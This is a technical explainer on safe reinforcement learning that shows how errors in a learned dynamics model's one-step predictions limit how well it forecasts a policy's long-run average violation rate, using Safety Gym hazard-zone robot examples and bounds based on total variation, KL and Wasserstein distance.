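# Bounding the average cost rate of a learned policy from errors in its dynamics predictions

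## The setting: a policy, a learned model and a limit on average cost

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error how to act over many steps. Some of these systems fit a model of their environment to recorded experience, try out courses of action in the model, and carry out the one that does best there. If the designers have also set a limit on how often the system may do something harmful, they can use the model to forecast that frequency before anyone runs the system. Small errors in the model's predictions of single steps can cause small or large errors in the forecast, and the theory of Markov chains explains fairly exactly what determines their size.

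### A robot and a hazard zone

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, November 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot drives to a series of goal positions across a floor scattered with hazard zones. The zones are circles on the ground that don't slow or block the robot, so it can save time by driving through them. Each step inside a zone has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0.

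At each time step the robot is in a state, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as its position and speed and the locations of the zones and the goal. The robot takes an action, which is a command to its motors, and then moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. These probabilities are the true dynamics, written P. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The states, actions and dynamics, together with a reward for reaching goals, make up a Markov decision process.

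A constrained Markov decision process adds costs and a limit d, and the task is to find the policy that earns the most reward among those whose cost stays within d. Ray and colleagues argue for keeping cost separate from reward because, if each step in a zone subtracted a penalty from the reward instead, the designer would have to guess how to weigh goals reached against hazards entered. With too small a penalty the robot learns to drive through the zones, and with too large a one it may learn nothing. No formula converts "at most 6% of steps in a zone" into the right penalty in advance, but it can be written directly as a constraint.

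The limit also means that the best policy may have to randomise, as Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some best policy takes the same action each time it visits a given state. But if always taking the short route through a zone would break the limit, and the long way round incurs no cost, the most rewarding permitted behaviour is to take the short route some of the time.

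### The average cost rate

Let c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on be the costs that the robot incurs at successive steps under a fixed policy. The average cost rate of the policy is

g = lim (1/N) · E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N] as N → ∞,

where E stands for the expectation, the average over everything that chance might do. With costs of 0 and 1, g is the long-run fraction of steps in violation. A step a million steps from now weighs as much in g as the next one. This suits a machine that runs on and on, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes the average setting in just those terms, as one of continuing tasks without resets. (Safety Gym does reset its robots, so the running example departs from it here and lets the robot run forever.)

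We can also compute g a second way. Fix a policy, and suppose we can predict violations just from whether the robot is on clear floor or inside a zone. At each step, the robot enters a zone with probability 0.02 if it is on clear floor, and leaves with probability 0.18 if it is inside one. On average, a visit to a zone then lasts 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6 steps, and the stretch of clear floor between visits lasts 1/0.02 = 50 steps. So the robot spends about 5.6 of every 55.6 steps in a zone, or 10%.

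These long-run shares, 90% clear and 10% hazard, form the policy's stationary distribution, written μ. It is called stationary because the shares don't change from one step to the next. At each step a share 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 moves from clear floor into a zone, and a share 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.018 moves back. The value of g is the sum of the cost in each state times the share of time spent there, which here is 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. *ACPO* (2023), which presents a training algorithm for average-cost constraints, writes the constrained quantity both as the limit and as an expectation under the stationary distribution. It first assumes ergodicity, which guarantees, among other things, that the long-run shares do not depend on where the robot started. A robot that can get permanently stuck in either of two places violates that assumption.

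### From recorded steps to a predicted rate

The designers of the planner do not know the numbers 0.02 and 0.18. They have a log of past transitions, each of which records a state, an action and the next state. For a small problem, they can estimate the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ by counting how often it did so in the log and dividing by the number of times a was tried in s. These estimates make up the learned dynamics model P̂. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this rule and uses a uniform distribution over all states for state-action pairs missing from the log, so part of a model may rest on no data. When there are too many states to list, the designers use a neural network instead of a table of probabilities and train it to predict next states that match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

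Suppose the robot's log holds 300 steps that began on clear floor, 3 of which ended in a zone, and 100 steps that began in a zone, 19 of which ended outside it. The estimated probabilities are then 0.01 for entering and 0.19 for leaving. Even with a true entry probability of 0.02, chance alone would produce three or fewer entries in 300 steps about 15% of the time. In the learned model, the robot spends 0.01/(0.01 + 0.19) = 5% of its steps in a zone. This is the predicted rate ĝ, the same long-run average as g but with P̂ in place of P.

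To choose a policy using P̂, a planner can solve a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Aggarwal and colleagues give one for finitely many states and actions. Its unknowns are the long-run shares ν(s,a), each the fraction of all steps at which the robot is in state s and takes action a. The shares must be non-negative and add up to 1. For every state, the share of steps that arrive there under the dynamics must equal the share spent there, which generalises the balance in the two-state example. The sum of ν(s,a) times the cost c(s,a) must not exceed the limit d. (They set the limit at zero, which amounts to subtracting d from every cost.) The solver finds the shares that meet these constraints and give the highest average reward. In state s, the resulting policy takes action a with probability ν(s,a) divided by the total share of s.

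The balance condition in that program contains the true P, which Aggarwal and colleagues say is seldom available. They then discuss methods that account for the uncertainty. A simpler alternative is to replace P with P̂ and solve the program. The resulting policy satisfies ĝ ≤ d by construction, but we can't yet conclude anything about the real floor from that.

Larger systems rarely solve a linear program. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of safety problems in systems that act on learned models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish planners that use the model at every decision from policies that train on imagined experience and may never use the model again. Designers can also use a model only to score policies obtained elsewhere. Each arrangement can produce a cost prediction that serves as ĝ.

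In the robot example with d = 0.06, the planner accepts the policy because the model's predicted cost rate is 0.05, but the true rate is 0.10, which exceeds the limit. From either state, the model misplaces only 0.01 of the next-state probability, yet its predicted long-run cost rate is off by 0.05. The question is how large g can be, given ĝ and a one-step prediction error δ, which measures how far the model's next-state probabilities are from the true ones. A usable answer has the form g ≤ ĝ + (something computable). A designer could then approve a policy only if the right-hand side is at most d.

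The predicted rate ĝ and the one-step error δ do not together determine whether a robot meets the limit. A second robot moves quickly in and out of zones. Its model gives a probability of 0.05 for entering a zone and 0.95 for leaving, while the true probabilities are 0.06 and 0.94. The predicted rate is again 0.05 and the one-step error again 0.01, but the true rate is 0.06, so this robot just meets the limit. It usually leaves a zone after one step, whereas the first robot stays for several more steps after a wrongly predicted entry. The bias function, which measures the extra cost of starting in one state rather than another, lets us express this difference in a formula.

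### Quantities that are easy to mistake for g

In safe reinforcement learning, different kinds of constraint have similar names. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations, and a guarantee about one can be useless for another.

Discounted cumulative cost is the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) defines both the set of policies that satisfy a discounted limit and the set that satisfy an average limit, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a hazard zone. If it drives safely for 500 steps and then parks in a zone forever, its discounted cost is 0.99⁵⁰⁰/(1 − 0.99), about 0.66. Multiplying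 by 1 − γ to put this on a per-step scale gives 0.0066, which is under a limit of 1%, but the average cost rate is 100%. Conversely, a robot that spends its first 100 steps in a zone and never enters one again has a discounted cost of 63% on the same scale but an average cost rate of zero.

The Safety Gym paper defines "cost rate" as the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of training steps, which is easy to confuse with the average cost rate of a single policy. Training passes through many policies, most of them worse than the final one, so the figure describes how much harm occurred during training rather than how the finished policy will behave. If violations occur on 20% of steps in one half of a training run and on none in the other, the cost rate is 10%, though the final policy may have g = 0. Ray and colleagues defend the measure because a lower value means that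 fewer unsafe things happened, but they concede that a much longer run can average away bad behaviour early on.

Then there is the probability that an episode, a run of fixed length, contains any violation at all. This can be almost anything for a given average. Here are three robots whose episodes last 100 steps:

| How the violations fall | Steps in violation | Episodes with at least one violation |
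|---|---|---|
| One episode in 100 passes wholly inside a zone | 1% | 1% |
| Every step is a violation with probability 0.01, independently of the others | 1% | 63% |
| Every episode has exactly one bad step | 1% | 100% |

Which robot is worst depends on the kind of harm. It is the last robot if a single entry into a zone wrecks the machine, and the first if the zone is merely hot and short visits do no damage.

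In their survey, Wachi and colleagues connect the average to the chance of any violation with an inequality: the probability that an episode contains a violation is at most the expected number of violating steps. For 100-step episodes with violations on 1% of steps, the expected number is 1, so the inequality gives no information, since every probability is at most 1. To guarantee a chance of at most 1% with this inequality, the average would have to be 0.01% or lower.

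*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same idea into the cost function. Let α be the permitted chance of a violation in an episode of T + 1 steps. An unsafe state then costs 1 − α/(T + 1) and a safe one −α/(T + 1). Without discounting, the costs of an episode add up to the number of unsafe steps minus α. Keeping their expected total at or below zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below α, which also keeps the chance of any violation at or below α. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the paper says. For example, the first robot in the table fails the test with α = 0.01 because its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, even though only 1% of its episodes contain a violation.

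### One run is not the average

Even if g itself, and not just ĝ, is within the limit, a particular robot can exceed the limit over a finite run. Suppose the first robot's model had been right, with a true rate of 0.05 against a limit of 0.06. Over 1,000 steps, roughly a quarter of its runs would still exceed 6%, because visits to a zone last about five steps each and a few extra visits are enough. Starting from clear floor, the robot has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps without entering a zone.

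Wang and colleagues compare the types of constraint on logical grounds. An expected cost budget restricts an average over runs, a chance constraint limits the probability of an event, and a rule for each step or run restricts what may happen in an individual execution. A planner can meet an expected cost budget and still permit a small set of severe violations, while a stricter rule may reject a plan whose mean cost is acceptable. They do not claim that any one formulation is safer in every setting, which seems right. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses the strict rule that no step may violate the constraint. One reason it gives is that individual runs can violate the constraint even at the optimum of the expected-cost problem.

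*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses a proposal by Haviv that falls between a limit on the expected average and a rule for every step. It requires the long-run average of the run itself to meet the limit with probability one. For example, suppose a robot slides into a pit inside a hazard zone at the very start with probability 0.05 and stays there, and otherwise never touches a zone. Its g is 0.05, but no run has that rate, because 19 runs in 20 have a rate of 0 and the remaining one has a rate of 1. With a limit of 0.06, the robot meets the limit on the expected average but violates Haviv's condition. The two conditions agree for a system that keeps returning to the same finite set of states, because the average over almost every run then converges to g.

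Averages can also hide periods above the limit when the policy keeps changing. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, a running total in which episodes below the limit offset those above it, from hard violation, which adds up only the excesses. If successive policies alternate between cost rates of 0 and 0.12 under a limit of 0.06, the soft total stays within 0.06 of zero, while the hard total grows by 0.06 with every second policy.

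### Hazards that carry no cost

The quantities above include only what the cost function penalizes. The first constrained level of Safety Gym's goal task contains a vase, a small block that represents a fragile object, but the cost function assigns no cost to hitting it. A policy that hits the vase whenever it is in the way can therefore have the same g as one that steers around it. A perfect model, with δ = 0, would predict the first policy's average cost exactly, but that cost would not include the damage to the vase.

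Wang and colleagues distinguish this failure, in which the hazard is absent from the criterion, from one in which the criterion includes the hazard but the model's prediction understates it. Understating the danger of a zone is an error in P̂, so a bound built on δ can account for it. Such a bound does not account for the vase, because it takes the cost function as given.

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that designers can get a cost function wrong, just as they can a reward function. Ray and colleagues reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human judgements also work for costs. They conjecture that a learned cost, such as "do not strike a person", will transfer between tasks more easily than a learned reward. They may be right. Better cost functions leave out fewer hazards, but a small g is no evidence of safety from the hazards they still leave out.

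## What one-step prediction error measures

The first robot's model misplaces 0.01 of the next-state probability. This error is a total variation distance, the form that most bounds on long-run cost use. Training software reports log loss or squared error instead, so a designer who wants a bound has to convert. Converting from log loss works but loosens the bound, and squared error generally can't be converted.

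### Total variation distance

For one state and action, the one-step prediction error in total variation is

δ = ½ Σ |P(s′) − P̂(s′)|, summed over all next states s′.

For the first robot on clear floor, this is ½(|0.98 − 0.99| + |0.02 − 0.01|) = 0.01. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give an equivalent definition: δ is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If δ is 0.01, the model's probability of entering a zone on the next step is within 0.01 of the truth, and so is its probability of anything else that could happen on that step. Expectations obey a similar rule. The model's expected value for any function of the next state is off by at most δ times the span of the function, which is its largest value minus its smallest. (Some authors leave out the ½, so their distances run from 0 to 2.)

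The guarantee limits absolute error rather than relative error, which matters for rare events. If a model gives a collision a probability of 0.0001 and δ is 0.01, the true probability could be as high as 0.0101, about a hundred times higher.

Designers can't compute δ from a log. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) points out that a log contains only samples from the true distribution. Counting outcomes doesn't help for a robot with continuous positions and speeds, because the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. Its log has one next state for each state and action, and one outcome isn't enough to distinguish a probability of 0.02 from 0.01.

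### From log loss to total variation

The log loss of a recorded transition is −log P̂(s′), which is small if the model gave a high probability to what happened. Its expected value under the true dynamics has two parts:

expected log loss = entropy of P + KL(P‖P̂),

where KL(P‖P̂) = Σ P(s′) log(P(s′)/P̂(s′)).

The entropy is the loss from using the true dynamics as the model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the excess loss due to the model's errors. Both are in nats if the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions agree. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a state that can occur, such as a violation, but this error can be detected from the logged data only if they contain such a violation.

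Pinsker's inequality converts the divergence into a bound on total variation: δ ≤ √(KL/2). This holds for each state and action separately, and a designer usually knows only an average. Jensen's inequality covers that step. Because the square root curves downwards, the average of several square roots is at most the square root of the average, so

mean δ ≤ mean √(KL/2) ≤ √(mean KL/2).

Ross and Bagnell use this result to connect a model's training loss to the performance of the resulting policy, though they define the distance without the factor of ½. An average excess loss of 0.02 nats allows a mean δ of up to √(0.02/2) = 0.1. To guarantee a mean δ of at most 0.01, the excess loss must be at most 0.0002 nats, a hundred times smaller.

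Both steps can loosen the bound considerably. On clear floor, the divergence of the first robot's model is 0.0039 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives δ ≤ 0.044, more than four times the true value of 0.01. Inside a zone, where the probabilities are less extreme, the true δ is the same, but the divergence is 0.00033 nats and the bound is 0.013. Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events, such as violations under a reasonable policy.

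*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, presents a refined version that helps here. Let p be the true probability of a violation and q the model's. If p is larger than q, the refined inequality implies KL ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), and solving for p gives

p ≤ q + KL + √(2q·KL + KL²).

On clear floor this limits the true entry probability to 0.024, whereas the ordinary inequality allows 0.054. The truth is 0.02.

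Jensen's inequality loosens the bound most when the errors are concentrated in a few cases. Suppose the divergence is 2 nats in 1% of cases and zero in the rest. The average is 0.02 nats, so the bound on the mean δ is again 0.1, but the actual mean is at most 0.01 because δ never exceeds 1.

Pinsker's inequality gives no information at a divergence of 2 nats or more. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) presents it alongside the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, δ ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), which stays below 1 at any finite divergence but already gives 0.93 at 2 nats. Models of complicated systems easily reach 2 nats because the divergence adds up over independent parts of the state. For example, a hundred sensor readings with an excess loss of 0.02 nats each total 2 nats. The bounds are high mostly because δ itself is large. If each error is a small shift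 in a reading with Gaussian noise, the true δ for the hundred readings together is 0.68, even if only three of them are relevant to the hazard.

### The noise floor

These bounds use the excess loss, which is the log loss minus the entropy of the true dynamics, but training software reports the total loss. Suppose a model has an average log loss of 0.70 nats. If the system is a fair coin, the entropy is 0.693 nats, so the excess is about 0.007 and δ is at most 0.06. If the system is fully predictable, the entropy is zero, so the excess is 0.70 and δ is at most 0.59. Designers seldom know which case they are closer to, because they would need the true dynamics to compute the entropy.

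The loss is enough to compare two models that predict the same thing. The entropy is the same for both, so the difference in loss is exactly the difference in divergence. But a bound on the violation rate requires the size of the divergence, not just a ranking of the models.

Even the ranking can fail when the model predicts a compressed version of the state, which is common when the raw state is a camera image. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) explains why. If the compression is learned along with the model, the prediction target and its entropy depend on which compression is learned. A high loss may then come from a bad model or from a good model of a noisy target. Training can also lower the loss through a compression that discards whatever is hard to predict.

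In a system with finitely many states, entropy is never negative, so designers can get a crude bound on δ by treating the entire loss as excess. For the first robot on clear floor, the loss is 0.102 nats, which gives δ ≤ 0.23, while the true value is 0.01. This does not work with continuous states, because log loss then uses probability densities, whose entropy can be negative.

### Squared error and a coin flip

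Many models output a single next state instead of a distribution. Designers usually train these by minimising the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the predicted state and the recorded one.

Suppose a robot on a narrow strip of safe floor always skids off one side or the other, so that its next state is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the hazard is any state of size 1 or more. If the model predicts x with certainty, its expected squared error is ½(x − 1)² + ½(x + 1)² = x² + 1, which is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 1. Since 0 is a safe state, the model then predicts a violation rate of 0, but the true rate is 1. The total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is also 1, its maximum.

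Letting the model represent uncertainty helps only if it can represent the right kind. Luo and colleagues describe the usual choice, a Gaussian with a learned mean and variance. Here, the Gaussian with the lowest log loss has mean 0 and variance 1, and it puts 32% of its probability on the hazard, which is better than 0% but far below the correct 100%. A model that assigns probability 1/2 to each of +1 and −1 is exactly right, but the expected squared error between one sample from it and the real outcome is 2, twice that of the model that always predicts 0.

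Jiang uses the gap between squared error and total variation to suggest a possible explanation for why model-based reinforcement learning is notorious for errors that compound over many steps, although in theory its errors accumulate no faster than those of rival methods, and sometimes more slowly. The theory assumes a small one-step error in total variation. Practitioners in deep reinforcement learning mostly train deterministic models on squared error, which does not make the total variation small without further assumptions. The problem may therefore be the one-step error itself rather than how it accumulates. As some evidence, Jiang cites Talvitie's finding that models of raw pixels easily generate images that the real system could never produce. The state 0 in the coin-flip example is impossible in the same way. A model with a small total variation error would produce such states only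 rarely.

Squared error is the right measure when the noise is Gaussian with a known, fixed variance, because minimising it is then the same as minimising log loss. An error m in the predicted mean gives KL = m²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation error δ by m/(2σ). If the noise in a robot's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm and the predicted mean is off by 1 cm, δ is at most 0.05. If the standard deviation is only 1 mm, the same error makes δ nearly 1. The total variation error is larger for the more predictable robot, even though a 1 cm error would be equally acceptable for planning in both cases.

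### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein-1 distance takes account of how far apart the predicted and true states are. If each distribution is a pile of earth, it is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for it with an example in which the environment randomly adds or subtracts c₁ and the model randomly adds or subtracts c₂. Unless the two constants are equal, the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, however close the constants are, whereas the Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|.

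If the Wasserstein distance W is small, the model's expectations are accurate for functions that change gradually. If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance (that is, if it is Lipschitz with constant L), the model's expected value for it is off by at most L·W. Jiang suggests that this is why squared error often works in practice. When the environment and the model are both deterministic, W is the distance between the true and predicted next states, and a small distance is enough if the value function in the model is smooth.

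However, the cost of a violation jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the hazard. Let c₁ = 1.01 and c₂ = 1.00, and let the hazard be any state of size 1.005 or more. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01, but the predicted violation rate is 0 and the true rate is 1. Shrinking the coin flip has the same effect. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a model replaces random noise by its mean, its Wasserstein error equals the average size of the noise. If the robot skids 1 cm to either side and the safe strip ends 1 cm away on each side, the error is only 1 cm, but the model predicts none of the violations.

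A designer can repair this with a buffer. Suppose we match the true and predicted next states in the way that minimises the average distance between them. By Markov's inequality, the two are more than r apart with probability at most W/r. Whenever they are within r of each other and the true state is in the hazard, the predicted state is in the hazard enlarged by r on all sides. Therefore

true probability of the hazard ≤ predicted probability of the enlarged hazard + W/r.

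Gibbs and Su use this argument to compare the Wasserstein distance with another metric. With W = 1 cm and a buffer of 20 cm, the extra term is 0.05, which would use up most of a limit of 0.06. The planner therefore needs a much smaller W or a much wider buffer around the zones.

In a bounded space, a small total variation error δ guarantees a small Wasserstein error W, because W is at most δ times the greatest distance between any two states. The reverse holds only if distinct states are some minimum distance apart. In a continuous space, W can shrink to zero while δ stays at 1. How Wasserstein errors affect the long-run rate depends on whether the dynamics pull nearby states together, as discussed under recurrence.

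### Error measured through chosen functions

Total variation and Wasserstein distance are both integral probability metrics. An integral probability metric is the largest difference between the true and predicted expectations of any function in a chosen set of functions of the next state. Bozkurt and colleagues obtain total variation, up to a factor of 2, from functions of limited span, and Wasserstein distance from functions of limited slope. A smaller set gives a smaller distance, but that distance bounds the prediction error for fewer functions.

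The smallest such set contains a single function. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) defines one error using a single function and another using the Wasserstein distance. It finds that the single-function version gives the tighter bound and the Wasserstein version is easier to interpret. For an average cost, the single function is the bias function. Suppose a robot's camera model predicts the wrong wall colour, but the colour has no effect on future costs. Total variation includes that error, while an error measured through the bias function does not.

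The relevant function depends on the policy and the dynamics, and neither is settled while the model is still in training, so some methods require accuracy for a whole class of candidate functions. Others compare predicted rewards with recorded ones, without evaluating the states in between. The best known is the MuZero loss, named after a program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games. The loss runs the model forward from a recorded state with the recorded actions and penalises squared errors in the predicted rewards.

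Jiang constructs a case where the true model does worse on this loss than a false one. Restated in terms of costs, the example has a start state that leads to A or C with equal probability. In A, the action "left" costs 1 and "right" costs 0, and in C the costs are reversed. In a third state, B, which never occurs, both actions cost ½. The true model samples A or C independently of what really happened, so half its cost predictions are off by 1 and its expected loss is ½. A model that always predicts B is off by ½ every time, for a loss of ¼. Minimizing the loss therefore selects the second model, even with unlimited data. The policy that goes left in A and right in C always incurs a cost of 1, but this model predicts ½.

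Deterministic systems avoid this problem but have another. In Jiang's second example, a false model predicts a return of 100 for choosing "right" at every step, when the true return is 0. Its reward predictions are correct for every other sequence of actions. If each logged run consists of 20 random actions, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the error. Log loss on the next states would reveal it almost at once, because the model predicts the wrong state after a single "right".

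*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to the family of value-aware losses that includes MuZero's. As normally used, these losses do not always recover the correct model and value function. The paper proposes corrections and concludes that a deterministic model can be enough for accurate values, but that learning a calibrated stochastic model still has advantages.

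### Which states the error refers to

A statement that δ is 0.01 is incomplete unless it specifies the states and actions. δ may be the largest error over all of them, or an average over some distribution. Luo and colleagues give a bound on value errors for each version, and remark that in practice it is hard to make the largest error small, or even to assess it. A designer can't determine the largest error from a log, because the log may contain no data from the worst state. If the noise floor is low enough, the designer can estimate the average error over the states and actions in the log.

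An average error of 0.01 can mean that δ is 0.01 everywhere, or that the model is perfect in 99% of cases and completely wrong in the other 1%. The difference matters little if the policy visits states as often as the log does, but a great deal if it spends half its time in the bad 1%. A planner that optimises against the model may well select a policy that does this.

Designers normally test a model on transitions held out from training, where every input is a real state. But when a planner runs the model for many steps, each input after the first is the model's previous output.

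Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a model can have the lowest one-step error possible for its type and still be useless for planning. In his test game, Shooter, a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, but it gets everything else right. When it is run on its own predictions, it soon draws a misplaced bullseye. The resulting image resembles nothing in the training data, so the next prediction is worse, and after a few steps the targets themselves tend to vanish. Another model of the same type makes identical errors on real images, so no test on held-out data could distinguish the two, but it gives sensible predictions for faulty images and works for planning.

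Talvitie's remedy is to measure what he calls the hallucinated one-step error. The same policy runs in the environment and in the model from the same start. After some steps, the environment is in state s and the model is in state z, which may be impossible in the environment. The error compares the model's prediction from z with the true next-state distribution from s. If it is low, the model predicts the true next state well even after earlier mistakes have put it in the wrong state. For deterministic environments and blind policies, which choose actions without looking at the state, Talvitie proves that this error gives a tighter bound on value errors than the ordinary one-step error.

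Both conditions matter. Suppose a fair coin lands on the first step and then lies still forever. Even a perfect model, run separately from the environment, shows a different face from the real coin half of the time. Its hallucinated error after the toss is ½ in total variation, though its one-step error is zero. A policy that chooses randomly among actions based on what it sees can cause the same mismatch in a deterministic environment. Talvitie defends the first condition by arguing that much apparent randomness is really unmodelled complexity, which is fair for Atari games. The second is harder to accept for constrained problems, because a policy that steers around hazard zones has to see where they are.

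The cost function must also assign a cost to states that exist only in the model. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) observes that a reward function can be perfect on every reachable state and still assign any value to the others. He shows that such a function can lead to catastrophic planning when the dynamics model is flawed. Likewise, two cost functions that agree on every state the robot can reach give the same g but can give different values of ĝ.

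## How one-step errors build up over a horizon

When a planner runs a model for many steps, each prediction starts from the previous one, so early errors affect later predictions. In a deterministic system, the distance between the predicted and real states may grow exponentially. In a random system, a designer can instead track the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of being in each state. This difference grows at most linearly with the number of steps and never exceeds 1, but even a tiny one-step error can bring it close to 1 over a long enough run.

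### The distance between two trajectories

Suppose a robot moves deterministically. Let f(s) be the true next state from state s, and let f̂(s) be the model's prediction, which is off by at most ε. The robot and the model start from the same state. After t steps the robot is at s_t, the model's prediction is ŝ_t, and e(t) is the distance between them. On the next step,

e(t+1) = |f(s_t) − f̂(ŝ_t)| ≤ |f(s_t) − f(ŝ_t)| + |f(ŝ_t) − f̂(ŝ_t)|.

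The last term is a fresh prediction error, so it is at most ε. The term before it is what the true dynamics make of the existing gap. If one step never multiplies the distance between two states by more than L, then

e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε,

and since e(0) = 0, repeating this gives

e(t) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)).

With a one-step error of 1 cm (ε = 0.01 in metres), small changes in L make a large difference:

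| L | Where the robot drives | Bound after 50 steps | Later growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | In a channel whose sides push it back towards the middle | 10 cm | None; it never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 10 cm |
| 1 | On a flat floor | 50 cm | 1 cm per step |
| 1.1 | Along a ridge, where the slope carries it further off line | 11.6 m | About 10% per step |

The derivation also works if we add and subtract f̂(s_t) instead of f(ŝ_t). L then describes how strongly the model stretches distances, and the new error at each step is measured at the real state s_t. Tests on held-out data also measure errors at real states, so a bound based on them needs the model's L. Using the true dynamics' L requires knowing the model's errors at states it has predicted, which is where Talvitie's Shooter model went wrong. If the error is at most ε at every state, real or predicted, both versions hold and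 the designer can use the smaller L.

This suggests training the model so that its L stays small, and Luo and colleagues describe such constraints as a way to control compounding error. But the constraint forces prediction errors if the real system stretches distances more than the model is allowed to. Suppose the true dynamics move two states from 1 m apart to 1.1 m apart, while the model can leave them at most 0.9 m apart. The model's two predictions must be off by at least 0.2 m in total, so at least one is off by 0.1 m or more.

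Asadi and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for random systems under a fixed sequence of actions, using the Wasserstein distance instead of the distance between two points. They note that compounding error also occurs outside reinforcement learning and cite Lorenz's 1972 work as an early observation of it.

The bound can be far too pessimistic because it multiplies the accumulated error by L, the worst-case stretching factor, at every step. When L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the horizon, but the actual error may not. Consider a robot that coasts without friction. Its state is its position and velocity, and at each step it moves by its current velocity. In Euclidean distance this system has L ≈ 1.62, so with ε = 0.01 the bound after 50 steps is about 460 million. The gap between the predicted and true states can't exceed about 12, because an error in velocity only adds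 the same amount to the position error at every later step.

### How the policy's reactions enter L

A policy that looks at the state will choose different actions in the real and the predicted state. Timor and colleagues analyse this case in a study of policies that learn entirely from imagined experience, scored by a learned reward model. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, assume that the next state changes by at most L_f times the combined change in state and action, and that the action changes by at most L_π times the change in state. A gap e in the state then produces a gap of at most L_π·e in the action, and together they produce a gap of at most L_f(1 + L_π)·e in the next state. The recursion therefore holds with

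L = L_f(1 + L_π).

Their simulation lemma converts the state error into an error in discounted reward. For costs, and multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on a per-step scale, it is

rate error ≤ ε_c + γ·L_c(1 + L_π)·ε/(1 − γL),

where ε_c is the largest error in the learned cost function and L_c is the most that the cost can change per unit of distance in state and action. The lemma requires γL < 1, since otherwise errors grow faster than the discounting shrinks them. For γ = 0.99, L must be below about 1.01. Timor and colleagues leave the case γL ≥ 1 open.

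The inequality held in all 525 simulated deterministic systems tested. In the tightest cases the bound almost equaled the actual error, so it can't be tightened much in general. At the median, however, it was about 65 times the actual error, so a designer who used it to approve policies would reject many harmless ones.

The bound is loose partly because the factor 1 + L_π treats every reaction of the policy as if it widened the gap between the real and predicted positions, when steering usually narrows it. For example, if a robot's position changes by exactly its action, and its policy is to move halfway back to the centre line at each step, any existing gap halves at each step. With one-step errors of at most ε = 1 cm, the gap never exceeds 2 cm. But here L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, so the formula gives L = 1.5, and the bound after 50 steps is about 12,750 km.

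*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an earlier bound that uses a single factor for the policy and the learned dynamics together, which can account for such corrections. The bound also covers policies that add Gaussian noise to their actions, in which case it depends on how quickly the average action and the amount of noise change from state to state.

Violation costs jump at the edge of a zone, so they have no finite L_c, but adding a buffer around the zones again makes a bound possible. In a deterministic system with L = 0.9 and ε = 1 cm, the real and predicted positions are never more than 10 cm apart. The true violation rate is therefore at most the rate at which the model's trajectory is inside zones enlarged by 10 cm, however long the robot runs. With L = 1, the buffer would have to widen by 1 cm per step and would soon cover the whole floor.

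### Growth in graph-structured models

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies models whose state is a network, such as a set of software agents and tools with links between those that interact. Each node updates its values using those of its neighbours, so an error in one node spreads along the links. When the links stay fixed, Song and Cai prove the same recursion as above, with L at most the product of two numbers. The first measures how strongly the model's weights amplify their inputs. The second, the network's spectral radius, measures how strongly the pattern of links can amplify values passed along it. A 50-node network has a spectral radius of 2 if the nodes form a chain and 49 if every node is linked to every other.

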